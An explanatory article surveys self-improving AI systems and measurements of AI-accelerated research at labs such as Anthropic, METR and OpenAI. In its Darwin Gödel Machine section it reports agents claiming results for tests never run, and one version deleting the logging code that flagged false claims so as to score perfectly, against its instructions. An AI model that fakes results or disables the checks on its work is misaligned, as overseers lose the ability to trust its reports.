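Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before learning the passages. Fine-tuning on the passages alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding notes the model wrote before SEAL training raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of SEAL, the model reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

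A self-edit can also specify how to carry out the update. For a set of visual puzzles, a one-billion-parameter Llama model chose how to vary the examples (by rotating them, for instance) and settings such as the learning rate. Its updates led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before it was trained to choose them. The test had only eight puzzles, which the team had picked because they were known to be solvable with good settings.

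SEAL changes part of the method, since the model gets better at preparing its own training material. But skill at writing notes about a passage doesn't obviously help with step 4, where the model learns to write better notes, and two rounds are too few to measure r. The gains in knowledge also accumulated poorly. When the team applied one self-edit after another to the same model, it gradually forgot the earlier passages.

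### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own code

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which gives the model instructions and tools and controls when it stops. This code is much easier to change than the model's parameters. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

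The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple programming agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose parameters never change. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. A language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests a change. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code, and the copy attempts a set of programming tasks. If the copy still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

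After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files and a procedure for writing several solutions and choosing among them.

Without the archive, the system always built on its latest version, and its SWE-bench score reached only about 23%, because a bad change affected every later version. The archive also keeps versions that look unpromising but can turn out to be ancestors of much better ones.

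In another comparison, the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents, and the score reached only about 39%. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better at improving agents, which makes sense because the job is itself a programming task. However, a single run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, so the team could do few repetitions, and chance may account for some of the difference. The frozen model also limits the gains, since better tools can only help it so much.

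The same freedom let one version cheat. Some agents had reported invented results for tests they had never run, so the team set up a loop to reduce this, using markers in the agent's log to detect false claims. The version that cheated got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions forbade this. In the earlier example of a judge with a blind spot, the model had to discover errors that the judge accepted, but an agent that can edit its own code may be able to create the blind spot.

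### AlphaEvolve: faster training for the next model

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has helped train the models it runs on. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini models then propose edits, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the better versions go into a database that supplies examples for later prompts.

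AlphaEvolve improved a kernel (a small, heavily used routine) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It made the kernel 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

The two kernel figures show how quickly such gains reach a limit. A 23% speedup cuts a kernel's running time by about 19%, so if that saves 1% of the total time, the kernel originally took up only about 5% of it. Even a kernel that ran instantly would save no more than that 5%. The general rule is Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process leaves the time spent on everything else unchanged.

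Gemini helped make the training of later Gemini models cheaper, so the loop does exist, but a 1% saving makes the next round only very slightly more productive. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each cycle takes months.

### Recursa: lessons about learning

*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model and the code around it fixed, but changes a store of written instructions, skills and memories that the model reads before it works on a task. The same model also acts as a "learner" that studies failed attempts, edits the store, and keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. The design is recursive because learners also record what went wrong in their own work, so a later learner can divide up or carry out the job better.

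They tested it on legal research in the files of a fictional law firm, with 150 tasks for learning and 100 for testing. An answer passed only if it met every criterion. On the test tasks, the pass rate rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. In one case, the agent at first looked only for contract clauses headed "No-Shop". After learning, it also recognised clauses that did the same thing under other headings, and found the right agreement.

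The evidence for compounding is much weaker than the evidence for learning. Groups of learners first worked separately on different topics, and the system merged their results. It then ran four more rounds on all the training tasks. If improvement had compounded, the last rounds should have been the best. But with DeepSeek, the 55% comes from the first of those extra rounds, which raised the test score from 48% but lowered the training score from 51.3% to 48.7%. With Qwen, the 46% comes from the merged results, before any of the extra rounds.

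Dividing the work among several learners helped more reliably. A single learner, working on all the tasks over several rounds, reached only 43% with DeepSeek and 37% with Qwen. The experiments didn't compare learners with and without memories of earlier learning, so it's unclear whether they made later rounds more productive. *Recursa* also needed outside judgement from another model, Qwen3.8-Max, which graded every answer against a prepared list of criteria.

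### The laboratories' own cycle

The largest loop of this kind includes people. AI companies use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so a better model may shorten the work on its successor. In 2026, several organisations tried to measure the size of this effect.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its value. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company expects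 the true figure was somewhat lower.

Outsiders disagree about what these numbers show. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that if the extra code is as good as the old code, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that all the staff's work, including meetings and thinking, sped up fourfold. METR (2026) had also judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey weak evidence because of its size and wording, and because people are poor at estimating such effects.

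Tests that score every model the same way are easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is weak evidence about the speed of real training, but the comparison between models is fair.

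Agents have also run a small research project on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. Claude-based agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

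By September, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Led" here means it could do most of a task from a general request, under human supervision.

### METR's estimate of the speedup

More output per researcher doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. METR therefore looked at the models themselves. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied unpublished data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures, most of which come from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

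| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's models on the index, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

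METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. Based on that guess, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which matches 2^0.8.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret some of it in several ways.

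The estimate agrees with other internal figures. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup from AI was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that, by METR's calculation, one indicator in the private version of the same document implied a factor of 1.97, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The estimate also surprised people who had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

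Mowshowitz also argues that, when unreleased models are included, a sustained increase in the speed of progress fits the data better than a single jump. The public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Even with the unreleased models, a year of data can establish a faster rate much more easily than a rate that keeps rising.

### OpenAI's uneven results

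OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

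Such unevenness limits the overall speedup. If a project consists of two equally long jobs, and agents make one ten times faster but don't speed up the other, the project takes 55% of the original time, an overall speedup of only 1.8 times. In its September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI accepts this point and expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind measures such as the amount of code written or the number of experiments run.

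### Will the speedup compound?

A laboratory that doubles its speed and stays at that speed has made one large gain. Gains compound only if the faster progress produces models that speed up the work further, for example to 3 and then 5 times the original speed.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues are more cautious, but they all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, in 2027 a company would rather give up its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

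The best argument that AI can speed up its own development is that most of the work is routine. Anthropic points out that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, are years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which AI is already good at. If each model takes over more of this work, people can focus on the small part that remains, and a better model also makes each experiment more productive. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

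The main counterargument is that thinking is only one input to research progress. Linch (2026) believes that recursive self-improvement has begun, but explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* why doubling progress through research work alone is hard. Researchers use up the easiest ideas first, and all experiments share a limited supply of chips. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of research work while compute stays fixed, doubling the pace takes four times the work, and doubling it again takes sixteen times the original amount. Linch concludes that AI must already be speeding up research work by far more than a factor of two. By the same reasoning, each further doubling of the pace requires a much larger improvement in the AI.

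Agents also compete with experiments for computing power. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Slow experiments are a separate constraint, because more chips don't always shorten them. Suppose a test of a new training method takes 30 days of preparation and analysis and 60 days of training. If AI cuts the preparation and analysis to three days, the test takes 63 days instead of 90, a speedup of 1.4. Even if AI did that work instantly, the speedup would be only 1.5. Researchers can run many tests side by side, but a test that depends on the result of an earlier one can't start until the earlier one finishes.

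AI might also ease this constraint by designing smaller experiments that predict the results of large ones, stopping unpromising runs early, or making training more efficient, as AlphaEvolve did on a small scale. If such savings arrive faster than the remaining ideas get harder, r could stay above 1 for some time without any new chips. METR's figures show that compute growth didn't cause the acceleration, but they don't show whether the acceleration would have continued without that growth, because the laboratories' supply of compute was growing throughout.

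### What people still decide

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

Anthropic tried to measure how well models judge what to do next in research. It deliberately selected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model in 51% of comparisons, and those of the best April 2026 model in 64%. But on 127 other moments,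 when the researcher's choice was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that progress on tasks with checkable answers doesn't imply progress in the judgement that open-ended research needs. In an experiment Salvaggio describes, models received the research questions behind unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the models' attempts. The models could do the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed instead of starting again. Copies of one model also tend to choose similar directions, so adding more of them may bring less variety than adding more people.

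These failures are consistent with the agents' success on the supervision problem, where people had supplied a score and an agent could measure after every attempt whether it was getting closer. In their survey, Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction into two problems. One is checking whether an idea worked, which depends on the quality of the verifier. The other is deciding which questions are worth testing, and a better verifier does not help with that. For example, a laboratory can measure precisely whether a new training method raises a benchmark score, but someone still has to decide whether that benchmark is the right thing to improve.
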